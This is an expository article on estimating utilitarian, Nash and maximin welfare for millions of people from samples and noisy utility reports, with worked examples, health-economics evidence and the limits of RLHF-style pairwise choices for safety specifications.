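# Estimating utilitarian, Nash and maximin outcomes for millions of people from samples and noisy reports

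## Three welfare rules and two sources of error

A welfare rule, which economists also call a social welfare function, combines the benefits a decision would bring to each person into a single number, so that a decision-maker can rank the alternatives. The three best-known rules are the utilitarian sum, which adds the benefits, the Nash product, which multiplies them, and maximin, which uses only the smallest. Each rule requires knowing the benefit to every person, which is feasible for a committee of five but not for a country of ten million. For a country, the ranking has to come from a few thousand people whose answers are only roughly right, and its reliability depends heavily on the rule.

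### Whose preferences a safety specification encodes

Survey statisticians and welfare economists have long studied this problem, and it now has a new use in formal AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification, also mathematical, states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does. One example in the paper is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, and its specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen while accepting those with medical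 uses.

The guarantee covers the specification as written, so the proof can hold even if the specification draws the line where most of the affected people would not want it. People disagree about where such lines belong, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists disagreement over how AI systems should behave among the problems of specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's risk criteria, ideally decided by collective deliberation. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British government research programme, warns that specifications may fail to reflect everyone they affect, and asks for "quantitative bargaining solutions" among other remedies.

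In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study the related question of which options a society should consent to, given what each person finds acceptable. They assume that the answer's legitimacy depends on how well it represents the people it affects. One of their three grounds for withholding consent is that an option comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, and the three welfare rules differ on this point.

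### The rules, written so that population size drops out

Suppose there are N stakeholders, the people whose utility the rule is supposed to count, and K options, such as candidate specifications. If the stakeholders reach no agreement, each ends up at a disagreement point, such as the status quo. Person i's gain from option k, $g_i(k)$, is their utility under k minus their utility at the disagreement point. The utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of gains, $\sum_i g_i(k)$, the Nash rule by their product, $\prod_i g_i(k)$, and maximin by the smallest gain, $\min_i g_i(k)$.

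The sum grows with N, and the product runs off towards zero or infinity. With ten million people whose gains are mostly around 0.6, the product is a decimal with more than two million zeros after the point. Two harmless changes remove the dependence on N. Dividing the sum by N leaves the ranking of options as it was. So does taking the logarithm of the product and then dividing by N, because the logarithm rises whenever its argument does. The quantities to estimate are then

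$$U(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(k),\qquad L(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln g_i(k),\qquad m(k)=\min_i g_i(k),$$

that is, the mean gain, the mean log gain and the lowest gain. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, go a step further and treat voters as draws from an unknown distribution, which turns the first two into an expected utility and an expected log utility.

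The Nash product makes sense only when every utility is strictly positive. If one person's gain is exactly 0, the product over all ten million people is 0, whatever the others get. Multiplying one person's utility scale by ten doesn't change the Nash ranking, because it adds ln 10 to that person's log utility under every option. The same change can alter the ranking under the sum or maximin, so those two rules need gains that are comparable between people.

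### A running example

Ten million people must choose among three options. Under A, 99% gain 0.60 and the other 1% (100,000 people) gain 0.02. Under B, the same two groups gain 0.59 and 0.30, respectively. Under C, everyone gains 0.55.

| Option | Gain of the 99% | Gain of the 1% | Mean gain | Mean log gain | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | **0.5942** | −0.545 | 0.02 |
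| B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.5871 | **−0.534** | 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.598 | **0.55** |

Each rule ranks a different option first. Moving from A to B takes 0.01 from each of 9.9 million people, a total of 99,000, and gives 0.28 to each of 100,000 people, a total of 28,000, so the sum is higher under A. The Nash product depends on proportional changes, which can be compared using logarithms. The majority loses less than 2% of what it had, while the minority's level rises fifteenfold, from 0.02 to 0.30. Weighted by population share, the majority's loss is 0.0166 on the log scale and the minority's gain is 0.0271, so the Nash product is higher under B. Maximin depends only on the worst-off person, so the 99% don't affect it as long as someone else has less. C ranks first under this rule because its worst-off person has 0.55.

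A leads B by only 0.0071 in mean gain and trails it by only about 0.0104 in mean log gain, so an estimate with larger errors may well put the wrong option first. The maximin margin is wide, 0.55 against 0.30, but the difficulty there is finding the worst-off people.

### The power-mean family

All three rules belong to one family. For a number p other than 0, the power mean of the gains is

$$M_p(k)=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(k)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

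At p = 1, the power mean is the mean gain. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the mean log gain, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest gain. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that the power mean of a fixed set of gains never falls as p rises. Lower values of p give more weight to people with small gains. In the running example, A has the highest power mean when p is above about 0.25, B when p is between about −5.8 and 0.25, and C when p is below about −5.8. C can therefore win under a rule less extreme than maximin, but that rule must give much more weight to small gains than Nash does.

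*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that only power means satisfy a particular list of axioms. Among them are that welfare rises when someone's utility rises, that it does not matter who holds which utility, that people with the same utility under both alternatives do not affect the ranking, and that doubling everyone's utility doubles welfare. Under a further axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving everyone's utility closer to an unchanged average never reduces welfare. This restricts p to 1 or less, so the utilitarian sum is the least egalitarian rule that the axioms permit, and maximin is the limit at the other end.

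In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues used this family with language models. They predicted how strongly each member of a group would agree with a candidate consensus statement, then combined the predictions into one score for the group. Their parameter, the degree of inequality aversion, equals 1 − p, so 0 gives the utilitarian rule, 1 gives Nash and infinity gives maximin.

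For estimation, the most important division within the power-mean family is between maximin and the other rules. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) replaces each gain g by $(g^p-1)/p$, or by ln g when p is 0. For any finite p, the average of these transformed gains ranks outcomes in the same order as the power mean, because the transformation is increasing. This average has one term per person, so a random sample is a natural way to estimate it. The minimum depends only on the lowest gain and, as Armstrong and Mattei note, can't be decomposed in this way.

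### Sampling error and elicitation noise

Suppose a surveyor picks n of the N stakeholders at random and asks each of them for their gain under one option. Person i gives the report

$$r_i=g_i+e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the elicitation noise, the difference between what the person reports and what they would actually gain. The simplest thing to do with the reports is to apply the rule to them as if they were the truth, which gives the plug-in estimate. For the mean gain, the error of the plug-in estimate splits exactly into two parts:

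$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} r_i-U=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} g_i-U\Big)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S} e_i,$$

with S for the set of people in the sample. The bracket is the sampling error. It arises because the chosen people are not a perfect miniature of the population, and it vanishes if the surveyor asks everybody. The last term is the average elicitation noise, which a census leaves in place.

Survey statisticians treat both kinds of error together as total survey error. According to the review *Total survey error*, by Groves and Lyberg, the idea arose early in the history of surveys as a way to examine the gap between the conditions under which a random sample gives unbiased estimates and the conditions surveyors meet in practice. Groves and Lyberg add that measuring each component requires a demanding survey design, and that most surveys do not attempt it.

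Besides asking where an error comes from, one can ask how it behaves over many repetitions. Salganik, in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, has the reader picture 1,000 runs of the same survey and the spread of results they would give. Write θ for the true value, $\hat\theta$ for the estimate from one run and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all possible runs. Then

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta,\qquad \text{variance}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta])^2\big],\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\text{variance}}.$$

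Bias is the distance from the centre of the spread of estimates to the truth, and variance measures how wide that spread is. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* recommends the standard error as easier to interpret than the variance, since it has the same scale as the estimate.

For the mean of n exact reports, with n much smaller than N, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where σ is the standard deviation of gains in the population. Under option A, σ is about 0.058, so 1,000 exact reports give a standard error of about 0.0018, and 4,000 give half of that. Statistics Canada observes that random errors tend to cancel out, but a larger sample does not reduce the bias from systematic errors. If people overstate their gains under B by 0.01 on average and describe A correctly, the estimated mean for B approaches 0.5971 as the sample grows. This is above A's 0.5942, so the utilitarian ranking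 is wrong however many people the surveyor asks. If they overstated both options by the same 0.01, both means would be too high but the ranking would be right.

Elicitation noise can add variance without bias, and sampling error can cause bias as well as variance. Reporting errors that come purely from carelessness, and are too high as often as too low, add variance to an estimated mean but no bias. Sampling alone can cause bias when the rule is not a mean, as with maximin. The lowest gain in a sample can be above the lowest gain in the population but never below it, so the plug-in estimate for maximin can err only upward, even when every report is honest and exact.

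Random errors cancel when gains are added, but not under every welfare rule. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 leave a sum of gains unchanged, but they change a sum of logarithms, and a minimum tends to select the report with the most negative error. Cousins shows that plug-in estimates of welfare are therefore biased in many cases, even though they converge on the truth as data accumulate.

### Individuals or groups

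Much of the literature applies these same formulas, under the same names, to the averages of a few groups instead of to individual people. Cousins first takes the mean utility within each group and then the power mean across groups. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) applies utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare to the values of M parties. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, define a group's welfare as the average over its members and let utilities vary arbitrarily between users. Their guarantee covers the average of every group on a list fixed in advance, so it does not protect a member who is far below their group's average.

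*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives the practical reason for grouping. With very many individuals the optimisation becomes too large to solve, but one can typically sort people into a few classes within which the differences are small or irrelevant. If the differences within a class are large and relevant, grouping can give badly wrong results, as the running example shows. Suppose the ten million people live in ten regions of one million each, and the rule is maximin over group averages.

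| How the 1% fall into groups | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over ten regions | 0.5942 | 0.5871 | 0.55 | A |
| All in one of the ten regions | 0.542 | 0.561 | 0.55 | B |
| A group of their own, with everyone else in a second | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.55 | C |

Each entry is the lowest group average under that option. Each option comes first in one row, even though the people, their gains and the rule are the same in every row. In the top row the regions are identical, so maximin over regions gives the same ranking as the utilitarian sum over individuals. Nash over regions does too, because the logarithm of one common average ranks options by that average. The group version agrees with the individual one only in the bottom row, where the members of each group are identical.

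The ranking also depends on how groups are weighted. Cousins allows groups to be weighted by size, so that splitting a group into subgroups with equal utility leaves welfare unchanged. If the two groups in the bottom row are weighted equally instead, the utilitarian averages become 0.31, 0.445 and 0.55, and even the utilitarian rule ranks C first. Equal weights may suit a negotiation between a few organisations, but in a population of ten million they count each member of the 1% group 99 times as heavily as each person in the other group.

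*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) examines a similar choice in aid programmes, which can direct help to particular people or to whole units such as districts. It finds that targeting units is more efficient when, among other things, data are expensive and a person's welfare is hard to predict. High inequality between units also favours targeting them, because a person's unit is then a good predictor of their welfare. Similarly, in welfare rules, group averages are a good substitute for individual gains to the extent that group membership predicts those gains. Group averages are also far easier to estimate. Maximin over ten regions requires ten means, each of which can be estimated from a sample of that region's residents, while maximin over individuals requires the gain of whoever is worst off among ten million people.

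## How noisy reports of utility are

Welfare rules, whether applied to individuals or to group averages, use people's answers to questions as inputs, and people often answer the same question differently a few weeks later. How much this matters depends on how people are asked, the kind of error and the rule. Strategic misreporting is a separate problem, so we assume here that everyone answers honestly.

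### Three ways to ask for a utility

All three rules need cardinal utilities, in which the size of a difference is meaningful. For example, going from 0.2 to 0.5 must be worth three times as much to a person as going from 0.2 to 0.3. Pairwise choices between options are easier to collect but give much less information about the size of these differences.

The standard gamble measures differences through risk. The interviewer fixes two anchors, a very good outcome with utility 1 and a very bad one with utility 0, and then looks for the lottery between them that the respondent likes exactly as much as the outcome in question. Take a member of the 1% in the running example, and option B. Would this person rather have B for certain, or a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst? They take the lottery. With a 30% chance of the best outcome they prefer B, with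 60% they prefer the lottery again, and at 50% they can't decide. If they maximise expected utility, B is worth as much to them as that last lottery:

$$u(B)=0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0=0.5.$$

The same procedure for the status quo ends at 20%, so the person's gain from B is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30, as in the running example. The weak point is the assumption about expected utility. Someone who dislikes gambling for its own sake will require better odds before accepting a gamble, so they will seem to value every sure outcome more highly than they do.

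Health economists more often use the time trade-off, which replaces risk with length of life. A respondent who would give up two of ten years with severe asthma to spend the other eight in full health values the condition at 0.8. This question has no answer for a state that the respondent considers worse than death, because even zero healthy years would be better than ten years in that state. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) tests a solution on 121 people by putting ten years of full health before the ten bad years. If the respondent finds this twenty-year life as good as x years in full health, the value of the state is (x − 10)/10. Someone who finds it as good as four healthy years values the state at −0.6, and the lowest possible value is −1.

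Time trade-off answers also depend on the length of life in the question. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) had 101 people in the UK value three osteoarthritis states, once over ten years and once over their own remaining life expectancy. Utilities tended to be lower in the life expectancy version, so at least one of the two questions produces biased answers.

Rating scales are the quickest method. *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* describes one that runs from 0, "the worst health you can imagine", to 100, the best. Respondents don't have to give anything up when they choose a rating, so there is no trade-off to establish how much the difference between 60 and 70 is worth. Each respondent also imagines their own endpoints.

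### Offset, scale and random noise

A simple model covers the errors of all three methods. Write $x_i(k)$ for the utility that person i reports for option k, and let k = 0 stand for the disagreement point. Then

$$x_i(k)=a_i+b_i\,u_i(k)+z_i(k).$$

The offset $a_i$ belongs to someone who places everything ten points too high. The scale $b_i$, a positive number, is below 1 for someone who squeezes all their answers into the middle of the range and above 1 for someone who uses the extremes freely. The random noise $z_i(k)$ changes from one answer to the next, averages zero, and has standard deviation s. Subtracting the report for the disagreement point gives the reported gain:

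$$r_i(k)=x_i(k)-x_i(0)=b_i\,g_i(k)+z_i(k)-z_i(0).$$

The elicitation noise in a reported gain is therefore $(b_i-1)\,g_i(k)+z_i(k)-z_i(0)$. The first term is systematic and the other two are random. The model is an approximation, since a dislike of gambling makes a person's scale nonlinear as well as shifting or stretching it.

### What happens when people answer twice

Asking the same people the same question on two occasions exposes the random part. If the noise is independent between occasions, the difference between the two answers has variance 2s², so s is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √2. Most studies instead report a reliability coefficient, typically the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variance in the answers that is not noise:

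$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the part that stays the same. That part includes the offset and the scale. A respondent who overstates everything by exactly 0.1 each time is perfectly reliable.

*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports standard-gamble values from 21 people in Lebanon, whom interviewers questioned twice, three to four weeks apart. Across 168 pairs of values, the intraclass correlation was 0.667 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.75). The average changed by only 0.009, but six of the 21 people changed their minds about which of two bad health states was the worst. The study's t-test implies that the differences between first and second answers had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so s is about 0.15 for a single answer, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

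In the running example, this much noise would exceed the variation in true gains. A reported gain is the difference between two answers, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.058 for the true gains under option A. If people's answers about policies were as noisy as these respondents' answers about health states, noise would make up about 93% of the variance in reported gains under A. The study is small and covers health states rather than policies, so 0.15 is only a rough guide to the size of s.

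Time trade-offs sometimes look far more reliable. Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, re-interviewed 162 people in China after two weeks and found an intraclass correlation of 0.958, with 59.3% of the values exactly the same. But the coefficient depends on τ, the standard deviation of the stable values, as well as on s. With s = 0.10, it is 0.69 if τ = 0.15 and 0.95 if τ = 0.45. A list of health states that runs from mild to very severe increases τ and so raises the coefficient, even if nobody answers more carefully. The options in a policy choice may be much closer together in value, which would lower it.

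In Indonesia, 226 respondents repeated their time trade-offs after two weeks, and the mean value rose by 0.042, according to *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques* (2018). This shift in the typical offset is six times the margin by which A leads B in mean gain. It would cancel out of the estimated gains if it raised the options and the status quo equally, but would substantially distort them if a surveyor asked about the status quo in one wave and the options in the next.

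Rating scales can be more repeatable than time trade-offs. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, unexplained residual error accounted for 17% of the variance in ratings and 33% in time trade-offs, and ratings also did better in retests after 3 to 16 days. This is weak evidence that ratings measure utility better, because people may just be reproducing their own offset and scale. Ratings also aren't always more repeatable. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, adolescents repeated all three methods, and the rank correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.20 to 0.40 whichever method they used.

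### Noise and real differences in attitudes to risk

A retest counts every change in a person's answer as noise, even when the person has really changed their mind. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates noise from real change for risk preference, which matters here because a standard gamble is a choice between risks. It uses 358 measures from 579,114 respondents, with retests at many different intervals. Random error lowers the correlation between two answers however soon the second one follows, whereas real change lowers it more as time passes, so the two can be distinguished by how the correlation falls over time.

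The estimated reliability of questions about how willing people are to take risks was 0.61. For behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, it was 0.25, so about three quarters of the variation between people was random error. Scores that combined several items were considerably more reliable than single answers.

Different measures also agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17. Noise explains part of this, because it multiplies the true correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two measures of the same trait with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would therefore correlate at only 0.39. But correlations between different types of measure were about 0.1 or lower, or about 0.26 or lower after correcting for noise. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures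 agreed. The methods seem to measure partly different things, and averaging more answers from one method will not remove that difference.

Correcting for noise can change conclusions in either direction. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) used repeated surveys of Caltech students to check answers against each other, which substantially changed the results of three classic experiments. But any such correction depends on a model. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that one can test whether people's risk preferences are stable only together with assumptions about the noise and how people differ.

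### Judgements of AI outputs

Questions for a safety specification would probably resemble ratings of AI behaviour more than ratings of health, and recent evidence on the noise in those ratings is mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If people choose their real favourite independently with probability q each time, and there are no ties, they agree with themselves with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 68% then implies q = 0.8, or one wrong choice in five.

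Ratings on a scale change by a similar amount when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated them again with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated images again after six months. Agreement was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and most changes were to the next point on the scale. However, the annotator had become more critical over time, so part of the change was a shift in their offset. All three samples are very small.

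Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) had more data and reached a more pessimistic view in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found this extreme case by searching for large inconsistencies, so it is weak evidence of how noisy ratings typically are. PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, is a better guide. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

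These inconsistencies didn't average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of this may be because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, excluding inconsistent respondents may remove one side of the disagreement.

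Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether people always have a utility to measure, because people answer questions they have no opinion on and form other opinions while answering. One could define $u_i(k)$ as a person's average answer over many repetitions, but that average depends on which wordings the surveyor uses. The error model works best for questions on which people already have a settled view.

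### A national value set built from 1,200 interviews

Health economists have to make decisions with data of this quality. One example is the UK's new value set for the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions with five levels each, which makes 3,125 possible states. A value set gives each state a number, with 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative numbers for anything worse. These numbers inform decisions about which treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. NICE, the body that makes these assessments in England, confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* from the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's association.

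*UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the protocol. Interviewers would question 1,200 adults, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group, and each person would value ten states by time trade-off. Together they would value 102 states, and a statistical model would estimate the values of the rest. The researchers recruited through mailouts, social media and word of mouth, so the sample matches the population on the quotas but is not random. They say they chose the sample size from experience in 27 countries, not from a calculation of sampling error.

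The exclusions mainly concern interviewers. An interview gets a red flag if, for example, the ten tasks took less than five minutes, or if the respondent valued the worst possible state at least 0.5 above the state they valued lowest. If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews have a flag, the team drops that interviewer's data. Respondents also see the ranking that their answers imply and can mark any value they would reconsider. The analysts leave out those values, but they don't exclude people for being inconsistent, which avoids the problem with the PluriHarms annotators.

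For states worse than death, the interviewers use the version with ten extra healthy years, which can't produce a value below −1. The analysts use a Tobit model, which treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower". The model also includes random effects, a separate term for each respondent that corresponds to the offset $a_i$. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), the team completed all 1,200 interviews and estimated the value of the worst state at −0.567.

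*Valuing health-related quality of life* presents an earlier set for England, which was based on 996 respondents and put the same state at −0.285. Sampling error can't easily explain a gap of 0.28, because answers between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the plain average of a thousand of them has a standard error of at most about 0.03. *EQ-5D population norms for England* points out that the two studies differed in population, elicitation tasks and statistical model. These differences evidently mattered more than the number of respondents.

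Value sets also average over respondents. The average is enough for a utilitarian comparison, but calculating the Nash product or maximin requires knowing how values vary from person to person, which a value set doesn't record.

### Which errors cancel between options

An error cancels between options if it leaves their ranking unchanged. We assume that the same people value every option, and we consider one kind of error at a time.

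If people report the disagreement point on the same scale as the options, subtracting it cancels any fixed offset, and every gain is correct. If the surveyor takes the disagreement point from another source, such as official records, person $i$'s offset $a_i$ remains and the reported gain is $g_i(k)+a_i$. The mean gain rises by the average offset under every option, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same. The Nash ranking can change, because the logarithm of $g_i(k)+a_i$ doesn't separate into a term for the gain and a term for the offset. Adding 0.10 to everyone's gains in the running example changes the mean log gain to −0.374 for A and −0.377 for B, so the Nash rule now ranks A first. The maximin ranking stays the same if everyone has the same offset, but offsets that differ between people can change who appears to be worst off.

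A scale error turns the gain into $b_i g_i(k)$. It cancels under the Nash rule, since it only adds $\ln b_i$ to the person's log gain from every option. In the utilitarian sum, $b_i$ is a weight on person i. The mean of the reported gains is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i b_i\,g_i(k)=\bar b\,U(k)+\mathrm{cov}(b,g(k)),$$

with $\bar b$ for the average scale. If scales are unrelated to gains, the covariance is zero and the ranking holds. Trouble comes when the people who gain from an option also use the scale differently. In the running example, B overtakes A in the sum if the minority's scale is more than about 3.5 times as wide as the majority's. Maximin is more sensitive. If the minority merely doubles its gains, B's lowest reported gain becomes 0.59 against 0.55 for C, and C loses its first place.

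Random noise in the report on an option cancels under none of the rules, although it averages out in the sum.

Noise in the report on the disagreement point behaves differently, because $z_i(0)$ enters all of a person's gains with the same sign. Anyone who overstates how good the status quo is will seem to gain too little from everything. In the sum, this drops out of the comparison:

$$r_i(A)-r_i(B)=b_i\,\big(g_i(A)-g_i(B)\big)+z_i(A)-z_i(B).$$

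Under the Nash rule, the shared error does not cancel, because the logarithm is steeper at small gains. If a member of the minority overstates the status quo by 0.01, their reported gain under A falls from 0.02 to 0.01, which lowers its logarithm by 0.69. Their reported gain under B falls from 0.30 to 0.29, which lowers its logarithm by only 0.03. The same error by a member of the majority changes the difference between their two logarithms by about 0.0003.

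Under maximin, the shared error can change whose gain determines the choice. If one member of the majority overstates the status quo by 0.30, their reported gains are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25 under A, B and C. They then have the lowest reported gain under B and C, so maximin picks B instead of C. With normally distributed noise and s = 0.15, about one respondent in 44 overstates the status quo by at least that much. An overstatement of 0.60 would give this person the lowest reported gain under all three options, so their preferences alone would determine the choice, and maximin would pick A.

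| Error in the reports | Utilitarian sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset, disagreement point reported on the same scale | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Fixed offset, disagreement point taken from elsewhere | Cancels between options | Remains | Remains, unless everyone has the same offset |
| Personal scale | Weights each person by $b_i$ | Cancels between options | Can change who seems worst off |
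| Random noise about an option | Averages out | Remains, with bias | Remains, with bias |
| Random noise about the disagreement point | Cancels between options | Remains, mostly through people with small gains | Moves all of a person's gains together and can make them seem worst off |

### Asking the same person again

Repeating questions both measures the random noise and reduces it. Half the average squared difference between two answers to the same question estimates the noise variance, s². If the noise is roughly normal, the relative standard error of this estimate from R pairs of answers is about $\sqrt{2/R}$, or about 10% when 200 people are retested. *Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, two rounds are also enough to recover how valuations are distributed across a population, which the Nash rule and maximin depend on. It also notes that repetition helps to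 control for measurement error.

Averaging m answers from each person divides the noise variance by m. Write σ for the standard deviation of true gains and ν² = 2s² for the noise variance of one reported gain. With n people and m rounds each, and with all scales equal to 1, the estimated mean gain has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sigma^2+\frac{\nu^2}{m}\Big).$$

For a fixed total number of answers, m = 1 is best, because adding people reduces both terms, while repeating questions reduces only the second. But the loss from repeating can be small. For option A, with the noise level from the Lebanese study, 10,000 people who answer once give a standard error of about 0.0022, and 2,500 people who answer four times give about 0.0025. The second design halves the noise in each person's gain, from 0.22 to 0.11. This helps with the Nash product and maximin, where adding people doesn't remove the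 bias that noise causes.

Costs favour repetition further. If recruiting a person costs $c_0$ and each round costs $c_1$, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

$$m=\frac{\nu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}}.$$

When recruitment costs four times as much as a round, the best number of rounds is two if noise and true variation are equally large, and seven or eight for option A. Few respondents would answer the eighth round as carefully as the first. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) recommends repeated choices to reduce measurement error, but warns that there must be enough rounds for people to learn and not so many that they tire. If people do learn, their later answers are better, so a plain average gives the early ones too much weight.

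The formulas also assume that the noise is fresh each time. If a respondent remembers the first answer and repeats it, the errors have some correlation ρ, and the noise variance of an average of m answers is

$$s^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m},$$

which never falls below ρs². The retest will also make the noise look smaller than it is, because half the average squared difference now estimates only (1 − ρ)s². Waiting longer between rounds weakens the memory but gives people time to change their minds. Neither a short gap nor a long one reveals a fixed offset or scale, since a person who uses the scale in an unusual way will use it in the same way next time.

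## What pairwise choices cannot reveal about welfare

In standard gambles, time trade-offs and rating scales, people give a number, but developers of AI systems mostly collect less information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models on people's judgements, an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly. Ge and colleagues point out that such datasets typically don't record who answered what, so each person may contribute as little as one bit of information.

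*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what pairwise choices reveal about welfare. Some of the gaps it describes would remain even with infinitely many respondents.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns utilities into choice probabilities. A person with utilities u(x) and u(y) for two options picks x with probability

$$\Pr(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))}},$$

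where η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If the utilities are equal, the choice is a coin flip. If η is very large, the person almost always picks the better option. At η = 5, a lead of 0.10 gives a 62% chance of picking the better option, and a lead of 0.59 gives 95%. Doubling that lead to 1.18 adds less than five percentage points, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

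If one person answers the same question many times independently, we can use the model to infer the difference in utility between the two options from how often they pick each one. For someone who picks x 95% of the time, the difference is ln(0.95/0.05)/5 = 0.59. Standard reward learning applies the same inference to the choices of a whole population, as if they all came from one person.

### The same choices from different totals

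In a population of four people with η = 5, one person gets 0.589 more utility from x than from y and picks x 95% of the time. The other three each get 0.124 more from y and pick x 35% of the time. Option x wins (0.95 + 3 × 0.35)/4 = 50% of comparisons, but total utility is higher under x because 0.589 is more than 3 × 0.124 = 0.372.

Swapping x and y gives a second population in which x still wins 50% of comparisons, but total welfare is higher under y. If each respondent answers one question, the two populations produce the same data, even though the utilitarian choice is x in the first and y in the second.

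Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises for any response curve that isn't a straight line. With a straight line, the win rate would directly measure the mean difference in utility. The Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight for small differences, so the error is sometimes small. In the running example with η = 5, A beats B in 50.9% of comparisons. Treating everyone as one person gives an estimated mean difference of 0.0075, close to the true 0.0071.

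Large differences in utility are harder to recover from pairwise choices. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two responses, with a utility of 1 for it and 0.5 for the first. The other 10% find the second response offensive, with a utility of −10 for it and 0.5 for the first. The second response has a lower mean utility than the first (−0.1 compared with 0.5), but with η = 1 it still wins about 56% of comparisons. It would win about as many if the minority's utility for it were −100, because they already choose the first response almost every time.

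### Indifference and division look alike

The Nash product and maximin also depend on how utility is spread across people. Suppose everyone gets a utility of 0.50 from a standard response. Response x is more cautious than the standard one, and response y is more formal. In population 1, people disagree about caution and don't care about formality. In population 2, it is the other way round.

| | Utility from x | Utility from y | Nash and maximin choice |
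|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.75 for half, 0.25 for half | 0.50 for everyone | y |
| Population 2 | 0.50 for everyone | 0.75 for half, 0.25 for half | x |

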